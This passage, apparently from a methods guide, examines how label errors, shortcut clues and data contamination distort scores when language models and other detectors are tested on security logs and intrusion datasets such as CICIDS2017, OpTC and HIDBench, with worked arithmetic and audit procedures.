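Whether a flow should be labelled "Attempted" also depends partly on how much of the log is judged at once. Engelen and colleagues argue that a detector that judges each flow in isolation can't link an empty connection to an attack. A language model that reads ten minutes of logs might be able to, because one rejected connection means little, but thirty to the same unfamiliar address suggest an infected machine. A tester who applies the corrected labels to longer windows should therefore reconsider how to treat the "Attempted" flows.

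### Later corrections and current use

In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) extended the work to the 2018 successor to CICIDS2017 and found further errors in how the attacks ran, how the software calculated the statistics, and what the documentation and labels said. They also worked out the unpublished labelling rules from the data, then corrected and released them. Such faults can be mundane. According to the instructions with their code, anyone rebuilding the 2018 data must first delete a stray file that contains the previous day's traffic and would produce duplicate flows.

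In *Errors in the CICIDS2017 Dataset and the Significant Differences in Detection Performances It Makes*, Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) found packets in the wrong order, duplicated packets, and attacks that the dataset's creators carried out but did not label correctly. They found that correcting these errors considerably changed the scores of supervised detectors, which learn from labelled examples.

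Other groups disagree about the size of the effect. Rosay, Cheval and colleagues (2022), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, rebuilt the flows with their own software, and every algorithm they tried improved significantly. Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-based anomaly detection across datasets of varied integrity*, found that a random forest stayed highly accurate on both the original and refined versions. The results of Engelen and colleagues suggest that both findings could be true, because an average can hide a large change in one class. Their random forest averaged 0.99 throughout, while its score on botnet traffic rose from 0.60 to 0.99.

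Label errors matter most when the detectors being compared are nearly perfect. Flood and colleagues reran LUCID, a neural network for spotting denial-of-service attacks, on CICIDS2017 and got an accuracy of 0.997. A much simpler random forest with three features did equally well. Most of the flows that either detector got wrong were failed connections of the kind that Engelen and colleagues relabelled, so most of the 0.3% error came from the labels. Without these flows, the random forest had a perfect score.

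CICIDS2017 exists in so many versions that readers can't tell from the name alone which data a paper used. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compares the class sizes that different papers report for the dataset, and no two papers match. A paper should name the release, the labelling and any later filtering.

In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) uses Liu and colleagues' release and follows their recommendation to count "Attempted" flows as benign. He then removes another 384,774 of the 2,099,971 usable flows. Some were exact duplicates, and others had identical statistics but different labels, so no detector could classify them all correctly. All four of his detectors caught at least 99.9% of known kinds of attack while wrongly flagging about 1% of benign flows. Even with corrected labels, this standard test was not a good guide to unfamiliar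 attacks. When he left one family of attacks out of the training data and tested on it, average detection fell to 76.2% for a random forest and between 22.8% and 40.2% for the others.

### Training labels and test labels

Detectors are trained on one part of CICIDS2017 and tested on another, so correcting the dataset changes both the training labels and the test labels. Errors in the training labels can make a detector worse, while errors in the test labels only distort its measured score. The gain in the botnet score may come from either correction, and the published table doesn't show how much each contributed. A researcher could separate the two effects by training one detector on the original labels and another on the corrected labels, then scoring both against the corrected test labels.

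In *ContraLog*, Dietz, Klede and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of label errors in the training data alone. Their detector learns what normal sequences of log messages look like, so its training data should contain no abnormal ones. They deliberately relabelled some abnormal sequences as normal in the training data for a file system called HDFS and left the test set unchanged. F1 fell from 83.1% with clean data to 73.5% at 3% contamination and 62.1% at 5%. Since the test labels stayed the same, F1 fell because the detector had become worse.

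Most log tests use a language model as its developer supplies it. That model has learned nothing from the tester's labels, so only errors in the test labels matter. If the tester trains the model further on labelled logs or includes labelled examples in the prompt, errors in those labels matter too.

### How a few wrong labels distort the score

In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 cases, 100 are attacks. The model catches 90 of the attacks and wrongly flags 99 (1%) of the 9,900 benign cases. Its true recall is 0.90 and its true precision is 90 / 189 = 0.48.

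Now suppose that 20 of the attacks have the label "benign" and 50 of the benign cases have the label "attack". Suppose also that these errors are independent of the model's, so that it catches 90% of the mislabelled attacks, as it does of the others, and flags 1% of the mislabelled benign cases. On average, the counts are:

| What happened | Label | Model answers "attack" | Model answers "benign" | Total |
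|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Attack | Benign | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Benign | Attack | 0.5 | 49.5 | 50 |
| Benign | Benign | 98.5 | 9,751.5 | 9,850 |

The scoring program relies only on the labels to determine what is an attack. It counts 80 + 50 = 130 attacks, of which the model flagged 72.5, and reports a recall of 0.56. Of the model's 189 flags, 72.5 match an "attack" label, so it reports a precision of 0.38. Only 70 of the 10,000 labels (0.7%) are wrong, but they make the model appear to miss nearly half of all attacks when it actually misses a tenth.

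The two kinds of label error do different damage.

| Label errors | Measured recall | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| 20 attacks labelled "benign" | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 50 benign cases labelled "attack" | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Benign cases labelled "attack" greatly lower recall, because the model correctly classifies nearly all of them as benign and each one counts as a miss. Fifty such cases are a tiny part of the benign traffic but 38% of the cases labelled "attack". Attacks labelled "benign" lower precision instead, because the model's correct detections count as false alarms. A tester who sees surprisingly low recall should check the attack labels first, and one who sees surprisingly many false alarms should check whether some of them are real attacks.

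### Errors that the labels share with the model

The calculations so far assumed independent errors. Suppose instead that the labelling again misses 20 attacks, but these include all 10 that the model misses, and there are no other label errors. The model caught all 80 remaining labelled attacks, so its measured recall is 80 / 80, or 100%, even though it misses one attack in ten. Its measured precision is 80 / 189 = 0.42.

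Errors of this sort are likely when the labels and the model rely on the same evidence, which is a risk when the labels come from detection rules or another language model. Attacks that leave few traces are also hard for both labellers and models to detect. In each case, the missed attacks drop out of the denominator of recall, so the labelling errors raise the score.

### Correcting for known error rates

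If the tester knows how often the labels are wrong, and the errors are independent of the model's, she can work back to the true scores. Call the share of real attacks labelled "benign" *m*, here 20 / 100 = 0.2, and the share of benign cases labelled "attack" *f*, here 50 / 9,900 = 0.00505. Among the 189 cases that the model flagged, let *x* be the number of real attacks and *y* the number of benign cases. She knows how many there are in total and how many have the label "attack":

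```
             x +       y = 189
     (1 − m) x +     f y = 72.5

so   x = (72.5 − 189 f) / (1 − m − f)
       = (72.5 − 0.95) / 0.795
       = 90
```

The same two equations apply to the 9,811 cases that the model did not flag, of which 57.5 are labelled "attack". The number of real attacks among them is (57.5 − 9,811*f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*) = 10. Recall is then 90 / (90 + 10) = 0.90 and precision is 90 / 189 = 0.48, which are the correct values.

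In practice, the method is very sensitive to errors in *f*. If the tester had estimated *f* as 0.3% instead of 0.5%, she would have calculated 35 missed attacks instead of 10, and a recall of 72%. With an estimate of 0.6%, the number of missed attacks is negative and recall exceeds 100%. When attacks are rare, even a very small error rate applies to a very large number of benign cases, and few audits are big enough to tell 0.3% from 0.6%. The equations also become unreliable as *m* + *f* approaches 1. At exactly 1, the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

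The correction fails when the model and the labels make the same errors. In the example where the labels miss the model's 10 missed attacks, *m* is 0.2 and *f* is 0. The formula turns the 80 flagged attacks into 80 / 0.8 = 100 and leaves the number of missed attacks at zero. Recall stays at 100%, and the "corrected" precision is 100 / 189, as far above the true 90 / 189 as the uncorrected 80 / 189 was below it. Error rates can also differ between kinds of attack, and the tester then needs a separate pair of rates for each kind.

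### Auditing the labels

Having people check a sample of the cases is more reliable. A shortcut is to check only the cases where the model and the label disagree, since there are few of them and either the model or the label must be wrong in each.

Reviewing only the cases where the model and the label disagree works rather well when their errors are independent. In the 10,000-case example there are about 174 disagreements, and correcting their labels brings recall to 0.92 and precision to 0.48. But every label the review changes turns one of the model's errors into a correct answer, so the score can only go up. When the errors are shared, the review finds the 10 mislabelled attacks that the model caught but not the 10 that it missed, because the model and the label agree on those, and measured recall stays at 100%. Reviewing only one model's disagreements also gives it an unfair advantage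 in a comparison with others.

A sounder audit goes like this:

1. Run the cheap checks on every case. Look for identical inputs with different labels, attack labels outside the times in the attack notes, attack cases that contain nothing from the attacker, and steps in the notes that match no labelled case. These would have caught many of the faults in CICIDS2017.
2. Sort the cases into four groups by label and by the model's answer: both "attack", both "benign", and the two kinds of disagreement. Draw a random sample from each group and note what share of the group it represents. If the test compares several models, group by all their answers.
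3. Shuffle the samples together and give them to two reviewers who work separately. Neither should see the label, the model's answer, the group or the other reviewer's verdict. They should have all the evidence there is, including notes and logs that the model never received, and "cannot tell" should be one of the permitted answers.
4. Have a third person settle the differences after reading both reviewers' reasons, and record the decision. If the evidence doesn't settle a case, it stays open.
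5. Scale the findings up to the full groups. If the reviewers read a tenth of a group and find three wrong labels, the group probably has about 30.

The reviewers should also record whether the evidence given to the model was enough to reach the verdict, because a correct label may depend on evidence the model wasn't given.

The hardest group to check is the one where the label and the model's answer are both "benign". In the shared-error example, this group has 9,811 cases, 10 of which are attacks. A random sample of 300 has about a 27% chance of including at least one attack. If it includes none, the tester concludes that recall is 100%. If it includes one, that case represents about 33 attacks in the group, and estimated recall drops to 73%. Reviewers would have to read about 2,500 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

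The tester has a better chance of finding label errors if she splits this group further. Cases that involve an address, account or machine from a known attack, or that a different kind of detector flagged, are more likely to be mislabelled. Reviewers can read most of those and a small random sample of the rest, as long as she scales up the error count for each part separately.

In *A New Hope for DARPA OpTC*, Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud (2025) describe a directed search of OpTC, the large collection of system logs that AuditBench draws on. They took the traffic between known victims and the attackers' control servers and looked for the same pattern on other machines. They found six machines that the official document doesn't mention but that had contacted the servers in the same or a very similar way. OpTC has no system logs for these six, so they can't have supplied AuditBench's benign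 windows, but the finding confirms that a machine's absence from an attack report is weak evidence that nothing happened to it.

### When the reviewers disagree

When attacks are rare, percentage agreement can overstate how well reviewers agree on which cases are attacks. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 cases, and each labels 10 as attacks, but only five of those are the same cases. They agree on 990 cases, or 99%, but disagree on 10 of the 15 that at least one of them called an attack. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, which here is 0.01² + 0.99² = 0.9802. Kappa is therefore (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) = 0.49.

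Kappa changes with the mix of cases, and an audit sample deliberately contains more doubtful cases than the full test does. It's best to publish the table of both reviewers' answers for each group so that readers can calculate what they need. High agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, especially if both started from the same preliminary label, as in SecLog-Bench.

Even experts might struggle to verify the ground truth, and detectors can contradict one another, according to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets. The same traffic can also be normal on one network and alarming on another. The survey doesn't give a rate of disagreement between analysts.

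OpTC allows an indirect measurement of how label errors affect scores, because two teams have relabelled its system logs from the same official account of the attacks. Majorczyk and colleagues compared their labels with those Nikulshin and Talhi published in 2024, and with cruder labels from the creators of a detector called Flash. They then scored the same detectors against each set.

| Detector and machine | Labels by | Precision | Recall | F1 |
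|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, machine 201 | Flash's creators | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Flash, machine 201 | Nikulshin and Talhi | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Flash, machine 201 | Majorczyk and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Graph auto-encoder, machine 201 | Nikulshin and Talhi | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Graph auto-encoder, machine 201 | Majorczyk and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Graph auto-encoder, machine 501 | Nikulshin and Talhi | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
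| Graph auto-encoder, machine 501 | Majorczyk and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

If the two careful labellings are closer to the truth, the labels from Flash's creators made its precision look far too low and its recall too high. The shared-error example shows the same pattern, where the labels leave out many attacks and include only ones that are easy to find.

Majorczyk and colleagues take the similar results under the two careful labellings as a sign of strong consensus. That is reasonable for Flash but harder to accept for the graph auto-encoder, a neural network that looks for unusual items in a graph of system activity. The auto-encoder does better on machine 201 than on machine 501 under Nikulshin and Talhi's labels, but worse under the other team's. If it raised the same alerts under both sets of labels, the precision and recall figures imply that Nikulshin and Talhi labelled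 as malicious nearly four times as much of machine 201's activity as the other team did.

Majorczyk and colleagues also repaired errors in the log records themselves, which took a month of computing and reduced the share of faulty events from 4.2% to 1.6%. The repairs changed the detectors' scores much less than the choice of labels did.

### Scoring under every plausible labelling

When more than one labelling is defensible, the tester should score every model under each and publish all the results. For the shop, that might mean scoring once with failed attacks counted as attacks, once with them counted as benign, and once with them left out. If one model beats another all three times, the comparison doesn't depend on which of these labellings is used, but if the order changes, the test hasn't shown which model is better.

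The same method works for individual cases that the audit leaves open. Suppose the settled cases include 100 attacks, of which the model caught 90, and 12 cases remain open, of which it flagged eight. Recall is highest if the eight flagged cases were attacks and the other four were benign, at 98 / 108, or 91%. It is lowest if the eight were benign and the four were attacks, at 90 / 104, or 87%. This four-point gap comes from the unsettled labels and is separate from the uncertainty due to the limited number of cases.

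## Choosing test cases and removing clues that give away the label

A test score can be misleading even when every label is correct if the model can tell attack cases from benign ones without recognising an attack. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the test data but is not evidence of an attack. In the shop test, the tester sent every attack from one machine, so its address appears in all 50 attack windows and in no benign window. If she ran most attacks at night while her scripted customers shopped by day, the hour predicts the label nearly as well.

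### Where the clues come from

A model can use some shortcuts only after seeing labelled examples. A model trained on part of the data can learn to associate the address 203.0.113.45 with attacks, but a model that gets each window separately, with no examples, can't, because nothing in its general knowledge connects the two. Other shortcuts need no examples, such as a program name like `WinBrute.exe`, which sounds like a password-guessing tool, or a burst of activity at 3 a.m., which looks odd.

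Many clues arise by accident when testers add attacks to ordinary traffic. *On generating network traffic datasets with synthetic attacks for intrusion detection* (Garcia C. et al., 2019) gives two examples. Some injected attacks had "time to live" values (which limit how far a packet can travel) that never occurred in the background traffic. A tool called FLAME inserted each artificial flow after a predictable delay. Text planted to manipulate the model also gives away the label if it appears only in attack cases.

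The time of day is harder to classify, because it can be real evidence. *OrgForge-IT* includes access at unusual hours among the behaviours a model should detect. The hour becomes a shortcut when it reflects the tester's schedule rather than the attacker's behaviour. Testers can mostly prevent this by running attacks at all hours and having some legitimate users work at night.

Window length can also give away the label. These are the windows that Anand and colleagues cut from OpTC for AuditBench's alert-judging task:

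| Windows | Length in seconds | Log lines |
|---|---|---|
| 5 attacks | 4, 10, 21, 93, 118 | 1,077 to 2,714 |
| 5 benign, chosen at random | 60 each | 2,784 to 10,950 |
| 5 benign, from a detector's false alarms | 20 each | 1,033 to 7,931 |

A program that answers "benign" whenever a window lasts exactly 20 or 60 seconds gets all 15 windows right without reading any events. One that answers "attack" for any window under 2,750 lines gets 13 right. The five models in the study probably didn't use either rule, since they had no labelled windows to learn from and received the logs in chunks of 400 lines. Anyone who trains a model on these windows should make the lengths equal first.

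Longer attack logs are also easier to detect by chance, because an attack counts as detected if the model flags any chunk of its window. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected all five OpTC attacks but also flagged 115 of the 145 benign chunks (79%). Random flagging at that rate would catch even the shortest attack log, which fills three chunks, 99% of the time, so the model's perfect recall is no evidence that it recognised anything. GPT-5 also detected all five attacks but flagged only 12 benign chunks (8%). Random flagging at that rate would catch all five about once in 200 tries, so GPT-5 must have responded to something in the attack windows.

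### Predictable background and conspicuous attacks

The most direct study of how such clues affect scores is *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs*, by Liu, Inam and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that corrected the CICIDS data. They argue that researchers usually consider only how realistic the attacks are, although attacks make up a very small part of the logs. They propose asking what activities a dataset contains, how synthetic its background is, and how conspicuous its attacks are.

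To answer these questions, they turn the logs into a provenance graph, which links processes to the files and connections they use. They then study the graph's neighbourhoods, which are small pieces of it, such as a process with the files it reads. Plotting when each neighbourhood occurs shows the contents of a dataset of more than 100 GB in one picture.

Liu and colleagues measure how synthetic the background is by autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and a copy of itself shifted in time. Suppose a script starts a cleaning job every ten minutes. If the tester counts the starts in each minute and shifts the series by ten minutes, the peaks line up and the correlation is close to 1. When a person opens a text editor at irregular times, no shift lines up the peaks. They compute autocorrelation on the training part of each dataset to identify process behaviours that recur at predictable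 intervals in the test part.

To measure conspicuousness, they compare the attack's neighbourhoods with the benign ones in the training data. If an attack produces 50 neighbourhoods and 10 of them also occur in normal operation, a detector that flags everything new would find the other 40, or 80% of the attack, without using any information about what attacks look like.

Liu and colleagues tested four detectors (R-CAID, FLASH, KAIROS and a graph neural network) on DARPA's Transparent Computing collections, which include E3 and E5, and on OpTC, ATLAS and ATLASv2. Synthetic background activity greatly inflated every detector's true negative rate, the share of benign cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Conspicuous attacks raised the true positive rate (recall). The team also controlled for both factors to assess the detectors more fully.

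The mix of benign cases can greatly affect the true negative rate. In an invented example, 9,500 of 10,000 benign cases are scheduled jobs and 500 are human activity. A detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the jobs and 10% of the human activity, which makes about 60 false alarms. Its true negative rate is 99.4% overall but only 90% on human activity.

None of the four detectors was a language model. They had learned what was normal from earlier logs in the same dataset, which an off-the-shelf language model has not done. The arithmetic in the example applies to any system, because easy benign cases dilute the difficult ones, but the size of the effect may differ for language models. A language model recognises routine jobs from general knowledge instead of from their timetable. In a sample output that Sun and colleagues published with HIDBench, Claude Opus 4.6 dismisses a FreeBSD machine's scheduled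 tasks, log rotation and mail delivery as standard. Standard jobs are therefore probably easy cases for language models too, but a company's own scheduled scripts may not be.

Researchers who test language models need to reassess how conspicuous each attack is. An attack stands out to a trained detector if nothing like it has happened on that machine before, but it stands out to a language model if it would look odd to someone who has never seen the machine. For example, if a harmless script with a sinister name runs every morning, the detector would treat it as normal, while the language model would treat it as suspicious.

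The test set should keep some repetition. Microsoft's *Accelerating detection engineering using AI assisted synthetic attack logs generation* (2026) notes that real security telemetry often consists of repeated benign activity. It is better to keep the scheduled jobs and report their false positive rate separately from the rate for human activity. Human activity is harder to imitate. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) found more complex benign activity in industrial logs than in the DARPA collections. For network traffic, *Benchmarking the Benchmark* (2021) found that two real-world datasets of different origin resembled each other more than either resembled the synthetic ones.

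### Windows cut around known attacks

HIDBench uses the known time of each attack to choose the input, so each window contains a documented attack and an equal period before and after it. Sun and colleagues did this because the full logs contain millions of events, while the smallest input limit among their nine models was 131,072 tokens (words or pieces of words). Windows cut at fixed intervals would also have been almost entirely benign.

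Because HIDBench builds each window around a known attack, it doesn't test whether a model can decide which hour of which machine's log deserves attention, as a system in use must. The attack also always occupies the middle third of the window, so a program that flagged everything there would catch every labelled event and, if events arrived evenly, would have three times the precision of random guessing. Before the last stage, Sun and colleagues shuffle the items the model sees, which at least removes the clue from their position in the list.

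A more serious problem is that every window contains an attack, so a model that assumes there is one is always right. The prompt for the last stage asks whether the graph indicates malicious activity, but the answer format only has fields for an attack narrative, its steps and the suspicious items. The prompt also tells the model to look out for specific tools, including Metasploit and PowerShell. The false positive rates therefore cover benign events close to a real attack and don't show how often a model would report an attack when there is none. This could happen often, since in a preliminary study for *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025), language models tended to label normal but uncommon behaviour as malicious when the logs contained no attack.

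These are HIDBench's results from May 2026, averaged over the nine models:

| Data | Events | Malicious | Average precision | Average MCC | Best MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 CADETS | 39,198 | 52 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.60 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| E3 THEIA | 121,263 | 64 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.28 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| E3 TRACE | 106,395 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 (four models tied) |
| E5 CADETS | 83,323 | 18 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.40 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
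| E5 THEIA | 112,741 | 56 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| E5 TRACE | 61,892 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.71 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| NodLink HW17 | 481 | 16 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.67 (GPT-5.2) |
| NodLink HW20 | 1,217 | 43 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.74 (Qwen3.6-Plus) |
| NodLink WIN10 | 2,411 | 136 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.37 (GPT-4.1) |

The averages here come from the per-model results. The paper's text gives an average precision of 0.614 for E5, but the per-model figures average about 0.15, so the text is probably wrong. The fall from E3 to E5 is even steeper than it would be with the text's average.

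Sun and colleagues attribute this fall to noisier logs and more ambiguous attacks. They attribute the low scores on WIN10, which has the highest share of malicious events, to several attacks overlapping in time. Both explanations are plausible, but some of the differences rest on very few events. On E5 TRACE, the precision and MCC figures imply that all nine models found every malicious event. If so, Claude Opus 4.6, with a precision of 0.50, raised 3 false alarms among some 62,000 events, while the seven models with a precision of 0.20 raised 12 each.

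Leakage also occurs in detectors that are not language models. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) audited the released code of nine such detectors in *Where the Numbers Come From*. MAGIC removes every link that touches a labelled attack item from its training data, which also include events from after the test period. The code for MAGIC, Orthrus, Velox and ThreaTrace uses test labels to choose which trained version or threshold to report.

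Moon and colleagues measured how much scores change when the test labels aren't used to choose which version of a detector to report. Across 160 trained detectors in four configurations, the average score fell by between 0.16 and 0.33, but the order of the detectors stayed the same. The score runs from 0 to 1 and summarises how many attack campaigns a detector finds at each level of precision. HIDBench uses its labels differently, so these figures don't transfer, but its results may also be more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how well any of them would do on a whole log.

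A tester can cut the log at fixed clock times before looking at the labels, and include days without attacks. Attacks then fall anywhere in a window, and windows with and without attacks have the same length, so neither position nor length gives away the label. If running every window costs too much, she can keep all the attack windows and a random sample of the others, and record the fraction sampled so that she can scale up the false alarm count. For a triage test, she can cut the same kind of window around each of a detector's alerts, whether true or false.

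### Benign cases that resemble attacks

A test is also too easy if its benign cases look nothing like attacks. In AuditBench's lab scenarios, nothing else was happening on the machine. One data theft scenario is only 13 lines after processing, so the model has to understand those lines without having to find the theft among a day of the owner's work.

The five windows from false alarms of the Velox detector are meant to be harder. Anand and colleagues publish a single false positive rate for these and the five random OpTC windows together, so the effect of the false alarms alone isn't known. The combined OpTC rate can still be set beside the lab rate:

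| Model | Benign lab chunks flagged, of 21 | Benign OpTC chunks flagged, of 145 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 12 (8%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 24 (17%) |
| GPT-5 | 3 (14%) | 12 (8%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 (86%) | 115 (79%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 (86%) | 116 (80%) |

Llama 4 Maverick had an F1 of 1.00 on the lab data. On OpTC it again caught all five attacks, but its F1 was 0.29. Part of that drop comes from OpTC having seven times as many benign chunks, but this doesn't explain why the model's false positive rate rose from 0 to 17%. The three models that raised false alarms on the lab data did slightly better on OpTC, so the harder cases changed how the models compared as well as their scores.

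Mistakes shared by several models help show which benign cases are difficult. At least four of the five models raised a false alarm on each of 19 benign cases, all from OpTC data. In 18 of these cases, the models' explanations relied heavily on names, such as those of files and scheduled tasks. GPT-5 mini's explanation treated the names `invis.vbs` and `login_keys_64bit.bat` as suggesting password theft. Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanation described a scheduled task named `clear_logs` as the most damning evidence. The explanations for 17 of the 19 cases also cited the sequence of events. Four cases, including one where someone disabled system integrity checks, were hard to judge without knowing more about the organisation.

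The difficulty of a detector's false alarms depends on how the detector sets its threshold. Velox raises an alert when an item scores higher than every item in a validation period of normal activity. With *N* validation items, a new benign item of the same kind has a 1 / (*N* + 1) chance of scoring higher than all of them, so a short validation period produces many alarms about ordinary items. When Moon and colleagues shortened one trained detector's validation data, its median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464. A tester who uses a detector's false alarms as test cases should record the detector's version, its threshold and how much normal data it had.

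AuditBench's difficult cases have one remaining weakness. The attacks came from the official report and the false alarms from Velox, so a model might learn to distinguish events that Velox flags from events that a red team records. Taking both from the same detector's alerts would prevent this. The tester can also write benign entries that resemble her attacks. In the shop, a customer called O'Brien who searches for his own name sends the same `%27` as the database attack, and an administrator's nightly export of the customer table looks like data theft.

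### Checks before the main run

Three inexpensive checks show whether a test contains usable shortcuts.

| Check | Expected result if the test is sound | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| A program flags any case that contains a word from a list of known attack tools and commands | It does much worse than the language model | It scores about the same |
| A simple classifier gets only the length, line count, hour, machine and operating system of each case | MCC near 0 on cases it wasn't trained on | MCC clearly above 0 |
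| The tester renames tools and machines throughout the log, then asks the model again | Nearly all verdicts stay the same | Many attacks become "benign", or many false alarms disappear |

The tester should choose the keyword program's list of words before she looks at the test cases. If the program scores as well as the language model, the model may still have understood the attacks, but the test can't show that it did. She then needs attacks without the telltale words and benign cases that contain them, such as a security team's notes about a tool.

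The classifier that sees only metadata needs separate training and test cases, with no attack campaign in both, or it may memorise the campaign. A high score means the metadata contains a clue to the label, though a model given no labelled examples may be unable to use it. The clue is still worth removing because the next person to use the data may train a model on it.

Renaming an attack tool tests whether a model relies on its name. *From Alerts to Intelligence* reports a preliminary study in which every language model tested noticed the credential-theft tool `WinBrute.exe`. The models missed the attack tool drakon, which the attacker had renamed `/tmp/vUgefal`. In HIDBench's sample output, Claude Opus 4.6 flags `vUgefal`. Its first reasons are that the name looks random and the program runs from a folder for temporary files, but it also cites better evidence, such as the web server having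 written the file. The newer model may be more capable, but it was also given a window of logs cut around the attack, and its training data may have included descriptions of this well-known dataset.

Sun and colleagues argue that models do more than match obvious signs. They sorted the indicators that DeepSeek reported in four CADETS attacks into explicit ones, such as a suspicious program, and those it had to infer from context. By their counts, inferred indicators outnumber explicit ones in three of the attacks (6 to 4, 14 to 7 and 15 to 7), although they write that this is true of all four. The fourth has 6 inferred and 11 explicit. Some of the inferred indicators are folders like `/etc` that almost any program uses. Even many inferred indicators wouldn't establish that the model would have reached the same verdict without the suspicious program's strange name.

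New names should be plausible and dull, because a random string itself looks suspicious. For example, `/tmp/vUgefal` might become `/tmp/report-cache` in every command, path and process record where it occurs. The tester should also give some harmless programs sinister names. A known attack tool's name is legitimate evidence, so a model can reasonably use it. But attackers can easily rename their tools, and the score after renaming better predicts how the model will perform against those who do.

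### Deleting the evidence

The most revealing check is to delete the malicious lines from an attack case and ask the model again. The case is now benign, so the model should call it an attack no more often than it does other benign cases.

Suppose the shop model catches 40 of the 50 attacks, as before, and has a false positive rate of 10%. The tester deletes the attack requests from those 40 windows and asks the model about them again. If the model had been relying on the requests, she would expect it to label about four of the windows (10%) "attack", but it still labels 32 of them (80%) that way.

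The model's recall is still 0.80, since it flagged 40 of the 50 attack windows, but that no longer supports the claim that it recognises database attacks. Removing the evidence changed the verdict in only eight of those 40 windows. In the other 32, the model may have detected the attack and also had another reason to flag the window, or it may never have detected the attack. The tester can't count those 32 as recognition until she knows which.

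She first looks for traces of the attack that she missed. In 12 of the 32 windows, the attack had overloaded the database, causing some customers' requests to fail with server errors that she hadn't deleted. When she removes these too, the model's answer changes to "benign" in all 12, so it had been using real traces of the attack in those windows.

The explanations for the remaining 20 windows keep mentioning the time of night. She moves all their timestamps to the afternoon, and 16 become "benign". The other four match the number of false positives she would expect at a 10% rate on 40 windows. By this count, the model's verdict depended on traces of the attack in 8 + 12 = 20 of the 50 attack windows, a rate of 0.40, and the tester's habit of attacking at night explains many of the other verdicts.

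She needs two controls to be sure of this. Models can give different answers to the same question, so she should run the model again on the 40 unchanged windows. If three of them switch to "benign" anyway, about three of the eight changes after deletion could be chance. Deletion can also leave gaps, such as a process with no parent or a missing stretch of record numbers, which look suspicious because attackers wipe logs. She can test whether gaps alone cause alarms by deleting the same number of harmless lines from benign windows. In a lab, she can avoid gaps by running the same scripted customers again without the attack.

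The survival rate is hard to interpret without the ordinary false positive rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 79% of AuditBench's benign OpTC chunks, so if 80% of its attack verdicts on single chunks survived deletion, its tendency to flag most chunks would be enough to explain the result without any shortcut.

The tester can also reverse the experiment by copying the attack requests into ordinary afternoon windows and adjusting their times to fit. A model that detects the attack itself should flag about as many of these windows as it did of the original attack windows. If the shop model flags far fewer than 80% of them, that confirms that it depends on the hour, and the tester should spread her attacks over the whole day before rerunning the test.

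## Checking whether the model has already seen the logs or the answers

Removing clues from the test data doesn't help if the model has already been exposed to the data. *Contamination* is the model's exposure to the test logs or their answers before or during the test. If the tester posts her shop logs and labels on a public website, and a developer later trains a model on that page, the model may reproduce her labels without analysing the logs. Its score would then be a poor predictor of its performance on another shop's logs.

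General knowledge of attacks is not contamination. Recognising `UNION SELECT` as part of a database attack, for example, also helps a model with new logs. The distinction is less clear when the answer key comes from public knowledge, such as the Sigma rules behind the Cyber Defense Benchmark. A model trained on those rules has an advantage on the test, but so does a human analyst who has read them. This advantage matters if the tester wants to measure the ability to find unfamiliar patterns rather than knowledge of familiar ones.

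### Six routes

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the web. The date of the newest text in that collection is the training cutoff. The developers or their customers may then train the model further on a smaller collection, which is called fine-tuning. The model can be exposed to the test logs or their answers during pretraining, fine-tuning or the test itself.

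1. The pretraining text includes the logs. CICIDS2017 and the DARPA collections have been online for years. Huge compressed archives are probably less likely to become training text than the small samples that people copy out of them.
2. The pretraining text includes the answers. Attack reports, research papers and solutions to security exercises all describe what happened in a dataset. The HIDBench paper, for example, prints the file name `vUgefal` and an outside address among the signs of the E3 CADETS attacks.
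3. The fine-tuning data overlaps with the test, for instance because a company drew both from the same past incidents.
4. Near-duplicates end up on both sides of a random split between training and test data.
5. The prompt contains the answer. Some systems add worked examples to the prompt, or fetch similar past cases from a store of analysts' verdicts. If the store holds another alert from the same incident, the model can copy its verdict.
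6. An agent with web access looks up the answer during the test. A search for a strange file name may lead straight to the official attack report.

*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) separates exposure to the inputs alone from exposure to the inputs with their answers. A model trained only on the raw logs has no memorised labels to repeat, but one trained only on the attack report might identify the attack from a single file name in the log. Exposure doesn't always raise the score. The survey cites research in which the effect depended on model size, learning rate and when the leaked data appeared in training.

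The fourth route is easy to underestimate. Suppose the shop's 50 attack windows come from ten scripts that the tester ran five times each, and she puts a random 80% of the windows in the training set. Each test window shares its script with four other windows, and the chance that at least one of them is in the training set is about 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%.

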